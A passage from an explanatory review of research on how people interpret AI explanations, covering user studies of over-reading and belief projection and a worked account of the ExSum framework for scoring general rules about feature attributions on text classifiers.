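These strategies would work well on a model that simply adds up its features, but this model's features interacted, and participants found it hard to decide whether an outlier should change their general view. The sample did not help, because Chromik and colleagues chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The model was therefore wrong on half the requests in the table, although it was right on 83 per cent of the validation data.

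### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People may misjudge a random forest because the explanations of it are inaccurate. Xuan and colleagues ruled this out by using two transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and checking that every explanation matched the model.

They told 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, that the models predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each person worked with one kind of model and saw four explanations, each for a different disease and a different patient:

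- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall.
- Decision surface: a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
- Counterfactual: the smallest change that would have given the patient the other prediction.
- Model architecture: the equation or the tree itself.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to judge and one that it didn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For instance, a reader can work out from a decision surface whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would change the result, but not whether glucose and BMI are the most influential of the seven features, because the surface doesn't include the other five.

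| Explanation | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues give the 39 per cent figure in their text, and the approximate figures follow from their regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on the open statements for three of the four explanations. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only 1.9 times on average, and sometimes for statements that the explanation did settle. They seem to have assumed that an explanation would contain the answer to every question they were asked about it.

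Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations to understand are also the most misleading, but their data only partly support this. On the open statements, the counterfactual differed significantly from the other three types, but feature importance and the decision surface did not differ significantly from the model architecture. Participants found the architecture the hardest to understand, yet they over-read it about as often as the decision surface. A more convincing finding is that people who did well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones, so understanding what an explanation contains did not stop them from reading more into it.

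Each rate also depends on a single statement per model, and people had other reasons to accept some of these statements. With the feature importance chart for the logistic regression, the open statement was that higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show the direction of any effect, but many people would expect the statement to be true from what they know about diabetes. They may have answered from that knowledge instead of over-reading the chart.

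People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on the settled statements, but less confident on the open ones. The difference on the open statements was significant for feature importance and model architecture. The answer options may partly explain this, because someone who feels unsure may choose "cannot infer" for that reason alone. Still, a reader's confidence is not evidence that the explanation supports their conclusion.

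None of the open statements tested whether people generalise from one patient to the whole model. The ones about the decision surface and the counterfactual concerned the same patient's result. The study is therefore good evidence that people add to explanations, but only indirect evidence about how they generalise from them.

### What readers fill the gaps with

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, propose that people understand an AI system's behaviour in the same way as they understand human behaviour. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday categories people use for this. In their example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera led the software to identify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove too fast, hit a bump and left the road. A complete account has four components:

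- The causes that affected how the system represented the situation, here the sign and the debris.
- The internal representation that resulted, here a limit of 50 km/h.
- External causes, which affected the outcome without affecting the representation, here the bump.
- A contrast case, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

Most explanation methods leave gaps, and readers fill them by imagining what they would have thought in the system's place. Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the attribution highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume the model responds to the country and expect a different result with "Indian". Another may assume it responds to the type of food and expect a different result with "fish". The explanation fits both readings, and each reader could be wrong about how the model will label the next review.

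Explanations that describe the inside of a model can still mislead people about how it will behave on other inputs. Some methods report which concepts a model has detected, for example that it classified a cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers. If the picture contains whiskers, the reader will assume that the model responded to them, when it may have responded to blades of grass that look similar. The reader would then be surprised by the model's behaviour on a picture with grass and no whiskers.

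Jacovi and colleagues support their account with research on how people explain human behaviour, but they did not test it on readers of these explanations. It fits the results of Xuan and colleagues well, since the decision surface does not show how important each feature is and participants supplied this themselves. But the account predicts only that people will fill in missing information, and gives little basis for predicting what they will add.

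Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, claim that people project their own beliefs onto the model. Their participants looked at a photograph and predicted which of two categories an image classifier had chosen. People are good at recognising objects, so someone who projects would expect the classifier to be right, and would predict all of its correct classifications but none of its errors. The experiment contained two errors for every correct classification, so projecting would usually lead to the wrong prediction.

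| | No explanation | Examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the classifier was right | 85% | 79% |
| Correct predictions when the classifier was wrong | 33% | 44% |
| Correct predictions overall | 50% | 55% |

Without explanations, participants came closer to assuming the classifier would answer as they would than to guessing at random. The effect of familiarity is even stronger evidence that they projected their own judgments onto it. When the two categories were familiar, participants predicted the classifier's correct answers more often and its errors less often. Someone who can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier expects the classifier to do so too.

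Bayesian teaching is the remedy Yang and colleagues propose. The method simulates a learner and selects the examples most likely to lead that learner to the classifier's answer:

$$P_T(\text{examples})\propto f_L(y^*\mid d^*,\text{examples})$$

Here $d^*$ is the photograph, $y^*$ is the classifier's label for it, and $f_L$ is the probability that the simulated learner gives it the same label after seeing the examples. If the classifier labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", the method searches for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the simulated learner to label it "flagpole" too. Applying the same idea to pixels instead of whole pictures produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that matter most to the classification.

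Participants who saw both the examples and the maps predicted more of the classifier's errors but fewer of its correct answers. On the log-odds scale that Yang and colleagues use, the gain of 0.49 and the loss of 0.43 are almost the same size. This suggests that the explanations mostly made people more willing to expect an error on any image, and only slightly better at telling which images the classifier would get wrong. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a more accurate classifier, the explanations would reduce participants' total correct predictions once the classifier was right more than about 64 per cent of the time.

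Some evidence suggests that the explanations did more than create general doubt. The maps weakened the effect of familiarity, so participants relied less on their own judgement even for pictures they found easy. Carefully chosen examples also worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but they made no significant difference when it was wrong. They therefore do little to correct projection, because projecting already gives the correct prediction when the classifier is right.

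Belief projection would also explain some results of the other studies. It fits the diabetes statement and the behavior of the lenders, who searched for an anecdote to remember when an effect contradicted what they already believed about borrowers.

### Can better explanations prevent the mistakes?

A simple remedy is to state the scope of an explanation. For example, a doctor might read that an attribution applies only to this patient and does not mean that glucose is the most important factor in every case. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough, because an explanation leaves too many things unspecified to list them all, and readers would still have to understand the warning and apply it.

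In the earlier experiment with 200 people, every explanation came with a short description. The one for the decision surface stated that the other features stayed fixed, but most participants still concluded more from the chart than it supported. The descriptions explained only what the charts showed and did not warn against any particular conclusion. A direct warning about the most common mistake might work better, and it would be easy to test.

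Xuan, Sokol and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. Suppose an attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that the smallest sufficient change is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution corrects.

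They describe how much a second explanation $Y$ adds to a first explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the overlap between the two. Some overlap is desirable, because people can't combine explanations that have nothing in common. The formula doesn't yet give a number for a real pair, since the paper only suggests things one could count to measure $H$, such as the features or new concepts in an explanation. The paper has no experiment with users either.

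The pair in the heart example is also limited as a way to understand the whole model, because both explanations concern the same patient. The paper generally recommends combining different levels of detail, but it rejects pairing a counterfactual with global feature importance, on the grounds that readers would struggle to connect them.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving readers all the components of an account and letting them test their ideas on the model. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik built an interface along similar lines for another loan model. It shows the SHAP values of individual requests next to box plots of the SHAP values that each feature value received across the data. It also marks unusual contributions with an orange warning and explains the charts in short texts.

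The box plots address a weakness of single explanations. In the two-feature model from the previous section, a box plot for having feature 1 would cover both +0.25 and −0.25, which would show that the feature's effect depends on something else, but not what it depends on.

Sixteen people with graduate degrees explored this interface and then predicted the model's output on six fairly typical requests, with the box plots to help them. Eleven of them claimed to know at least which features were more important than others, but only six of those eleven made smaller errors than random guessing would. Across the whole group, six people did worse than guessing. Several participants liked the simple language of the texts, while others felt overwhelmed by the interactions between features. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the box plots, the warnings or the texts helped.

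Interaction alone is not enough. Participants in the first loan study could also draw new samples and try out invented requests, yet they answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly. When people choose for themselves what to try, someone who believes that credit history works independently of everything else has no particular reason to look for the request that would prove them wrong.

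Feedback on predictions doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter chooses the cases. It also had the clearest effect on how people rated their own understanding. The average online rating didn't change significantly after participants wrote about the model or predicted its outputs, but it fell by one point after they saw their test results. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of the moderated participants and 69 per cent of the online participants agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. One of those who had thought aloud said he would understand the model much better if he could repeat the task.

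He may be right, but nobody took a second test. The results show that feedback makes people more modest about what they know, but not whether it also teaches them how the model behaves. Researchers could test this by showing only half the participants their first results, then giving everyone a second set of requests.

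## How can a general claim about a model be written down and scored?

One participant in Chromik and colleagues' loan study found a request that contradicted his conclusion about credit history, but he couldn't tell whether it was a rare exception or one of many. To find out, he would have had to state his conclusion precisely and check it against all the requests in the data. ExSum ("explanation summary") is a framework for doing this. Its users write a general claim about a model as a rule that predicts attributions and score the rule on a whole dataset.

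Zhou and colleagues introduce the idea through an analogy with accuracy. Their example is a neural network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, a reviewer calls the plot shaky but the script "still memorable for some great one-liners", and the network correctly labels it positive. Nobody should conclude from this that the network is usually right about positive sentences, since a coin toss would also be right half the time. To support such a claim, people use a confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each label to each kind of input:

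| | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentences | 854 | 58 |
| Positive sentences | 22 | 887 |

The network got 887 of the 909 positive sentences right, or 97.6 per cent.

The example sentence also has a SHAP explanation, which gives "memorable" +0.48, "great" +0.37, "for" −0.02, "one-liners" −0.14 and "shaky" −0.39. A reader may plausibly conclude that very positive words get large positive attributions and that the network ignores words like "for". The evidence is again a single sentence, and there is no standard table of counts for checking the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues designed ExSum to check such claims.

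They divided all the attributions in the data by the same number, so that the largest has a size of 1. The +0.48 for "memorable" is therefore just under half the size of the largest attribution, not a rise of 48 percentage points in the predicted probability.

### Generalising first and interpreting afterwards

An attribution is a number with an exact definition. For example, one method replaces the numbers that represent a word inside the network with zeros and records how much the prediction changes. Another measures how sensitive the prediction is to tiny changes in those numbers. Readers tend to treat both as the word's "importance". Zhou and colleagues call the attribution a mathematical description (MD) and the reader's understanding of it a high-level interpretation (HL).

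People usually interpret each explanation as they read it and then generalise from their interpretations. ExSum reverses these steps. With $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as the inputs and $(g)$ marking a general statement, the two orders are:

$$\text{Usual order:}\quad \{x_i \to \mathrm{MD}_i \to \mathrm{HL}_i\}_{i=1}^{n} \;\to\; \mathrm{HL}^{(g)}$$

$$\text{ExSum:}\quad \{x_i \to \mathrm{MD}_i\}_{i=1}^{n} \;\to\; \mathrm{MD}^{(g)} \to \mathrm{HL}^{(g)}$$

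The order matters because people can check a general statement about numbers, but not one about loose impressions. Suppose zeroing out "great" lowers the prediction by 32 per cent in one sentence and by 4 per cent in another. Someone who noted only "important" and "not very important" has nothing definite to generalise from, while someone who kept the numbers can claim that the drop is usually between 4 and 32 per cent and test this on a thousand other sentences. They will also find which sentences break the claim, and can account for these exceptions when interpreting it.

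A rule that predicts SHAP values perfectly can still be misinterpreted. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that such a rule may not reveal how a small change to a feature would affect the model's output.

Rules can also describe the model's outputs instead of its attributions. *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023) compares the two approaches with a medical example. A rule about outputs might be that patients with cancer and a blood pressure above 160/100 have a high risk of death. An ExSum rule would be that a blood pressure above 160/100 has a large effect on the predicted risk.

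Zhou prefers rules about attributions because they can express patterns that hold whatever the output is, for example that two features always have similar attributions. They also work for text and images, where he considers it essentially impossible to learn a classifier made of logical rules. Finally, he argues that people already use LIME and SHAP to analyse their models, so they might as well do it systematically. However, any errors in the attributions carry over to an ExSum rule. If LIME misrepresents a model, a rule can summarise the LIME explanations perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

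### Units, rules and ranges

ExSum rules make predictions about units. A unit is one feature of one input, which for text means one word in one sentence. Zhou and colleagues write it as $u=(x,y,l)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its label and $l$ is the position of the feature. The unit's attribution is $e(u)$. If "memorable" occurs in two sentences, it forms two units, which can have very different attributions.

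A rule $r=\langle a,b\rangle$ consists of two functions. The applicability function $a$ returns 1 for units that the rule covers and 0 for all others. The behaviour function $b$ returns the set of attributions that the rule allows for a covered unit, which Zhou and colleagues call the behaviour range. The reader's conclusion about very positive words becomes:

$$a(u)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{sentiment}(x_l)\ge 0.638\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad b(u)=[0.479,\;1]$$

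The dataset includes a sentiment score for each word, and the score of "memorable" is 0.638. Words such as "flawless" and "charming" score higher, so the rule covers them too. The attribution range starts at 0.479 because that was the attribution of "memorable" in the example sentence. The rule is therefore that any word at least as positive as "memorable" has an attribution at least as high as "memorable" had in that sentence.

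The applicability function can also depend on the rest of the input or on the model's output. A rule might cover only words in long sentences, or only words in sentences where the model gives its chosen label a probability of 0.6 or less. Rules with such conditions can describe interactions between features. For the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is present, the rule "feature 1 has an attribution of +0.25 whenever it is present" is right at (1,0) but wrong at (1,1). If the rule applies only when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, it is always right.

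The range in the "memorable" rule is constant, but a range can also depend on the attributions of other words in the same input. For example, this rule claims that the first word of a sentence has a higher attribution than any other word in it:

$$a(u)=\mathbb{1}\{l=1\}\qquad\qquad b(u)=\Big(\max_{l'\ge 2} e_x^{(l')},\;1\Big]$$

Here $e_x^{(l')}$ is the attribution of the word at position $l'$. The first word's attribution must exceed 0.3 in a sentence where the highest attribution among the other words is 0.3, and 0.6 in a sentence where it is 0.6.

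Zhou and colleagues use a range of this kind for a model that judges whether two questions have the same meaning. If a word such as "travel" occurs once in each question, they expect the two occurrences to have similar attributions. With $s_u$ for the attribution of the word and $s_v$ for that of its match, the rule predicts

$$s_u\in[s_v-\alpha,\;s_v+\beta],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are margins that the author of the rule chooses. If both margins are 0.1 and "travel" has an attribution of 0.25 in the second question, the rule allows anything from 0.15 to 0.35 in the first. A constant range could not express this pattern, because matching words may have high attributions in one pair of questions and low ones in another. But someone who wants to use the rule on a new pair of questions must already know one of the two attributions, so it describes a regularity in the explanations more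 than it helps people to anticipate them.

The behaviour function may not use the unit's own attribution. Otherwise, a rule could simply return the number that it was supposed to predict.

A range can consist of more than one interval. The *ExSum Package Documentation*, the manual for the software that accompanies the paper, uses the range $[-1,-0.9]\cup[0.9,1]$ for a word whose attribution is always extreme, whether positive or negative.

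### Combining rules

One rule usually describes only a small part of a model's behaviour. The reader's conclusion about words like "for" needs its own rule, with a range around zero. Two rules may apply to the same word and predict different ranges. Zhou and colleagues define two ways to resolve such conflicts, and call the combined rules a rule union.

In a union by precedence, written $r>r'$, the first rule decides wherever it applies, and the second decides only where the first does not:

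$$b_{r>r'}(u)=\begin{cases}b(u) & \text{where } r \text{ applies}\\ b'(u) & \text{where only } r' \text{ applies}\end{cases}$$

In a union by intersection, written $r\,\&\,r'$, an attribution must satisfy both rules wherever both apply:

$$b_{r\,\&\,r'}(u)=\begin{cases}b(u)\cap b'(u) & \text{where both rules apply}\\ b(u) & \text{where only } r \text{ applies}\\ b'(u) & \text{where only } r' \text{ applies}\end{cases}$$

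Both kinds of union cover every unit that at least one of the rules covers. Suppose that one rule predicts [−0.4, 0.4] for verbs and another predicts [0.3, 1] for strongly positive words. A strongly positive verb such as "love" then gets a different range in each union:

| Union | Range for a strongly positive verb |
|---|---|
| Verbs > positive words | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| Positive words > verbs | [0.3, 1] |
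| Verbs & positive words | [0.3, 0.4] |

Precedence is convenient for exceptions. If positive adjectives behave differently from other positive words, the author can place a separate rule for them before the general one, which then applies only to the remaining words. Intersection treats the two rules equally, but it can produce predictions that neither rule's author would accept. If the range for verbs were [−0.2, 0.2], it would not overlap [0.3, 1], and the combined rule would be wrong about every strongly positive verb. Zhou and colleagues never found intersection preferable in their own two rule sets.

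Unions can be parts of larger unions, such as $(r_3>r_1)\,\&\,((r_4\,\&\,r_2)>r_5)$. The whole structure still has one applicability function and one behaviour function, so people can score it like a single rule.

A catch-all rule applies to every unit and has the lowest precedence, so it takes effect only where no other rule applies. It gives the union a prediction for every word in the data, though the catch-all rule's prediction may be very weak.

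### Coverage, validity and sharpness

Coverage is the share of units to which a rule applies:

$$\kappa(r)=\mathbb{E}_{U\sim\mathbb{P}_U}\big[a(U)\big]$$

The capital $U$ stands for a random unit, drawn by picking an input and then one of its features, with equal probability for each option at each step. Zhou explains that this gives every input the same total weight, so a word in a short sentence counts for more than a word in a long one. Suppose the data consist of a five-word sentence and a twenty-word sentence, and a rule covers one word in each. The coverage is the average of 1/5 and 1/20, which is 12.5 per cent, whereas a simple count would give 2 out of 25 words, or 8 per cent.

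Validity is the share of covered units whose attribution falls in the predicted range:

$$\nu(r)=\mathbb{E}_{U\sim\mathbb{P}_{a(U)}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{e(U)\in b(U)\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{a(U)}$ means drawing only from the units that the rule covers. The expression in curly brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

A rule can reach perfect validity by allowing every possible attribution, so validity needs a counterweight. Sharpness measures how rarely a random attribution would fall in the predicted range:

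$$\sigma(r)=\mathbb{E}_{U\sim\mathbb{P}_{a(U)}}\Big[1-\mathbb{P}_E\big(b(U)\setminus\{e(U)\}\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{P}_E$ is the distribution of attributions over all units, including those the rule does not cover. The symbol $\setminus\{e(U)\}$ means removing the unit's own attribution from the range before measuring it. The printed formula has $U$ instead of $e(U)$, but $U$ is a word in a sentence and the range contains numbers. The text makes clear that Zhou and colleagues mean the attribution.

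A dataset with ten units of equal weight is enough to calculate all three measures by hand. Their attributions are

$$-0.6,\quad -0.3,\quad -0.1,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0.05,\quad 0.1,\quad 0.3,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.7.$$

Suppose a rule for positive words predicts attributions in the range [0.2, 1] and covers four of the ten units, whose attributions are −0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Its coverage is therefore 40 per cent. Three of the four attributions are in the range, so its validity is 75 per cent.

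For sharpness, we have to look at each covered unit in turn. Three of the ten attributions fall in [0.2, 1]. The unit at −0.1 is not one of them, so there is nothing to remove, and it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For the unit at 0.3, removing its own attribution leaves two of the ten in the range, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The units at 0.5 and 0.7 also score 0.8. The sharpness is the average:

$$\sigma=\frac{0.7+0.8+0.8+0.8}{4}=0.775$$

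If we widen the range to [−0.2, 1], all four covered units fall inside it and validity rises to 100 per cent. But the range now contains eight of the ten attributions, or seven after removing the unit's own, so the sharpness is only 30 per cent. The same rule with two more extreme ranges completes the picture:

| Range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1] | 0% | 100% |
| [0.2, 1] | 75% | 77.5% |
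| [−0.2, 1] | 100% | 30% |
| [−1, 1] | 100% | 10% |

The last range allows every value, and its sharpness is above zero only because the dataset is so small that the unit's own attribution makes up a tenth of it.

Sharpness depends on how many attributions a range contains, not on how wide it is. The ranges [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.6, 1] have the same width, but five of the ten attributions fall in the first and only one in the second. Attributions often cluster around zero, so predicting that a word's attribution is small may look precise but exclude few of them.

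Zhou and colleagues exclude the unit's own attribution value from the sharpness calculation to avoid penalising a rule for correctly predicting a common value. Some methods give most words an attribution of exactly zero. Suppose 60 per cent of all words have zero, and a rule predicts zero for words like "the". This prediction is as precise as possible, but its sharpness would be 40 per cent without the correction. With the correction, its sharpness is 100 per cent for the words where the rule is right.

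The correction also makes sharpness depend partly on validity, although the two are supposed to measure different things. Where the rule is wrong, sharpness stays at 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues describe one minus the sharpness as the probability that a random attribution would be correct, but in the ten-unit example that probability is 30 per cent for the range [0.2, 1], while one minus the sharpness is 22.5 per cent. The difference disappears when attributions vary continuously, since any single value then has a probability of practically zero. For real data, Zhou and colleagues estimate $\mathbb{P}_E$ with kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth curve to the observed attributions.

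The paper also adapts validity and sharpness to explanations that consist of altered inputs and the model's predictions for them. Each rule then applies to a whole sentence and predicts how the model's output will respond to an edit. For example, replacing one actor's name with another should change the output by at most 0.05, and negating the sentence should move the output to the other side of 0.5. Validity is the share of edited sentences whose outputs fall in the expected range, and sharpness is how rarely a random prediction would fall in that range. Because these rules predict the model's outputs directly, they come closer than rules about attributions to what most people want to know about a model.

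### The "memorable" rule and the need for several numbers

The reader's conclusion about very positive words does badly when Zhou and colleagues score it on the film reviews:

| Range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness | Chance that a random attribution fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.479, 1] | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| [−0.01, 1] | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

Only 3.1 per cent of words at least as positive as "memorable" have attributions as high as "memorable" had in the example sentence. For the rule to be right about 90 per cent of the time, its attribution range must start at −0.01. The rule then means only that very positive words seldom count noticeably against a positive label, rather than that they strongly support one. That is also true of most other words, since 71.4 per cent of all attributions fall in the same range.

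Although the narrow rule is almost always wrong, its scores show that a very positive word is about 15 times as likely as a random word to have an attribution of 0.479 or more. The reader correctly associated such words with high attributions, but should not have expected a high attribution from any particular one. The figures also imply that only about a quarter of the attributions in this range belong to very positive words.

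Different ways of combining the measures into one overall score favour different rules. For example, a rule's validity can be compared with the chance that a random attribution fits. Dividing validity by that chance favours the narrow range, which scores about 15 against 1.3 for the wide range. Subtracting the chance from validity favours the wide range, by 19.0 percentage points to 2.9. The ratio is high when a rule finds a rare pattern, while the difference is high when a rule is right about many more words than chance would be. Which is more useful depends on what the user wants to do with the rule.

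Coverage adds a further trade-off, because a larger group of words tends to be more varied and so harder to describe with one narrow range. In the ten-unit example, suppose the positive word at −0.1 follows the word "not" and the other three do not. Excluding words that follow "not" lowers coverage from 40 to 30 per cent, but with the range [0.2, 1] validity rises to 100 per cent and sharpness to 80 per cent. Validity and sharpness alone would not show that the new rule leaves out the word at −0.1. Conversely, a rule that applies to every word has 100 per cent coverage even if it allows every attribution.

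High validity alone can't show that a model is biased, though people can easily forget this when they apply the framework. *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT News article, describes how a researcher could test a model for gender bias by writing one rule that male pronouns have positive attributions and another that female pronouns have negative ones. According to the article, high validity would mean that the model is likely biased. But if 90 per cent of all the words in the data had slightly positive attributions, the rule for male pronouns could reach 90 per cent validity even if the model treated them like any other word. An attribution of 0.001 would also count as much as one of 0.5. The researcher would need to report sharpness too, and to choose ranges that start far enough from zero to matter.

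### Writing and tuning the rules

A person writing a rule union starts with no rules and looks through explained sentences for a pattern among the words that no rule covers yet. They describe the pattern with an applicability function and a behaviour function, then adjust the numbers in both, such as the sentiment score at which a word counts as strongly positive. They repeat this for the words that remain uncovered, and add a catch-all rule at the end if any are left. Along the way, they may use the union's scores to decide whether to merge two rules, split one, or change their order.

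This depends on having suitable information about each word. For the film reviews, Zhou and colleagues used the word's sentiment score, part of speech, grammatical role and frequency, and whether it was part of a name. Some attributions are hard to anticipate even with this information. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a sentiment score of only 0.028, close to neutral, but an attribution of −0.82. Other tasks need different information, so for a model that answers questions, someone writing a claim might want to distinguish "what" from "when".

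The software helps the author find mistakes. According to the *ExSum Package Documentation*, it draws the predicted range for a word as a bar and marks the actual attribution with a dot, which is green if it falls inside the bar and red if it falls outside. The author can hide the correct predictions and study only the failures. The software also shows how the whole union's scores would change without a particular rule, which is useful because another rule may already describe the same words almost as well.

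The program can also tune the numbers automatically. The author chooses a target, such as a validity of at least 90 per cent, and the program tries values in small steps until one meets it. In the ten-unit example, it might start with the range [0.2, 1] and lower the bottom end by 0.01 at a time. Validity stays at 75 per cent until the bottom end reaches −0.10, where the fourth word falls inside the range and validity rises to 100 per cent. Widening the range to include that one word also brings in four uncovered words with attributions between 0 and 0.1, so sharpness falls from 77.5 to 30 per cent.

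A faster method, binary search, repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the answer. It reliably finds the nearest suitable value when the score never falls in the direction of the search. Widening a range meets this condition, because every attribution already inside the range stays inside, so validity can't fall. Binary search is less reliable for the sentiment threshold, because changing the threshold changes which words the rule covers, and validity can both rise and fall as a result.

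For their own rules, Zhou and colleagues mostly set a target of 90 per cent validity and accepted whatever sharpness resulted. This makes the rules easy to compare, because they are all correct about equally often and differ mainly in how much they exclude. But other targets are possible, and at 75 per cent the rule in the ten-unit example could have kept the range [0.2, 1].

A rule usually scores better on the sentences used to write it than on new ones. In the ten-unit example, the tuned range ends exactly at the lowest attribution among the covered words, so a new positive word at −0.12 would break the rule. Zhou and colleagues therefore write and tune the rules on a construction set and calculate the final scores on a separate evaluation set. The two sets had 300 and 1,910 sentences for the film reviews, and 500 and about 40,000 examples for the model that compares questions.

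The validity of rules about rare words is especially hard to measure on a small construction set. If the 300 sentences had 20 words each, a rule with 1.6 per cent coverage would apply to fewer than a hundred of those words, and its measured validity could easily be three percentage points too high or too low by chance. The evaluation set corrects for this only if the author doesn't revise the rules after seeing the scores. Even then, the scores apply only to data of the same kind, so anyone using the rules on restaurant reviews would have to recalculate the scores.

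Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours on each of their two rule unions, using the software. They suggest that a program could save time by proposing candidate rules. In Zewe's article, Zhou also hopes for help from AI, but Zewe stresses that people must stay involved to some extent because they have to understand the result.

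## What did the ExSum measures show on two text classifiers?

Zhou and colleagues tried ExSum on two neural networks that classify text. Both started as general language models, RoBERTa and BERT, and were then trained further for a single task.

| | Film reviews | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Is the sentence positive or negative? | Do the two questions have the same meaning? |
| Network | RoBERTa | BERT |
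| Accuracy | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Explanation method | SHAP | LIME |
| Examples for writing the rules | 300 | 500 |
| Examples for scoring the rules | 1,910 | about 40,000 |

The results date from 2022. Both networks are small by today's standards and only choose between two labels, so the findings may not carry over to systems that write whole answers.

### What simulated readers learn from a few explanations

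To estimate how well people can generalise from a few explanations, Zhou and colleagues wrote three procedures for turning film reviews and their explanations into rules. Each procedure is meant to imitate a kind of reader. The rules are about strongly positive words and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

- The belief-guided reader expects words of above-average positivity to have above-average attributions, and stop words to have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05. For stop words, the recipe averages this range with the one in the examples. If the examples ranged from −0.15 to 0.25, the rule would predict [−0.10, 0.15].
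- The quantile-fitting reader has no expectations. This recipe collects the attributions of the relevant words, drops the lowest and highest 5 per cent, and predicts the range that remains.
- The word-by-word reader makes a separate rule for every word in the examples, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of what it has seen.

Each simulated reader received 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. Zhou and colleagues chose the sentences either at random, repeating this five times, or with submodular pick, the LIME paper's procedure for selecting a varied set of examples.

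Validity was low with a single sentence for both ways of choosing it, and the random choices gave very different results from one repetition to the next. With ten sentences, only the quantile-fitting rule for stop words with randomly chosen sentences reached a validity above 80 per cent.

A rough calculation suggests why stop words did better. They make up nearly half of all words in the reviews, while the words that Zhou and colleagues later classed as strongly positive make up about 5 per cent. Ten sentences of 20 words would therefore contain about 95 stop words but only ten strongly positive words. If we draw $n$ values at random, the range from the lowest to the highest will on average contain this share of all further values:

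$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The share is 98 per cent for 95 words, 82 per cent for ten words, and zero for a single word, because the range is then just one point. Cutting off 5 per cent at each end lowers the first two figures to roughly 88 and 74 per cent.

The belief-guided reader had low validity overall because its beliefs about the network were often wrong. Submodular pick generally lowered validity too. It finds more unusual words, which helps the word-by-word reader cover more of the vocabulary, but it under-represents the common words that make up most of the text.

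After 30 sentences, the word-by-word reader had more than 500 rules, but they covered less than 60 per cent of the words in the data. The rules always held for the sentences they came from, but much less often for new ones. Words with similar meanings, such as "gorgeous" and "best", could have very different ranges. According to the paper's text, this reader had the highest validity, but in the detailed results in Zhou and colleagues' appendix, quantile-fitting had the highest validity for 10 and 30 sentences.

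These recipes are crude imitations of how people reason. Participants in the loan study compared outliers and changed one value at a time, and none of the recipes includes either step. A real reader might also refuse to generalise from one sentence. Still, the experiment shows that a handful of explanations often contains too little information to support even a simple rule about attributions.

### Nine rules for the film reviews

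For their own summary of the film-review network, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules and aimed for a validity of 90 per cent.

| Words | Predicted range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | [−1, 0.002] | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | [−1, −0.06] | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Strongly positive words | [0.01, 1] | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | [−1, −0.01] | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
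| Names of people | [−0.06, 0.1] | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | varies by word, on average [−0.07, 0.12] | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | [−0.15, 0.15] | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | [−0.11, 1] | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | [−1, 0.05] | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |
| **All rules, on the 1,910 scoring sentences** | | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

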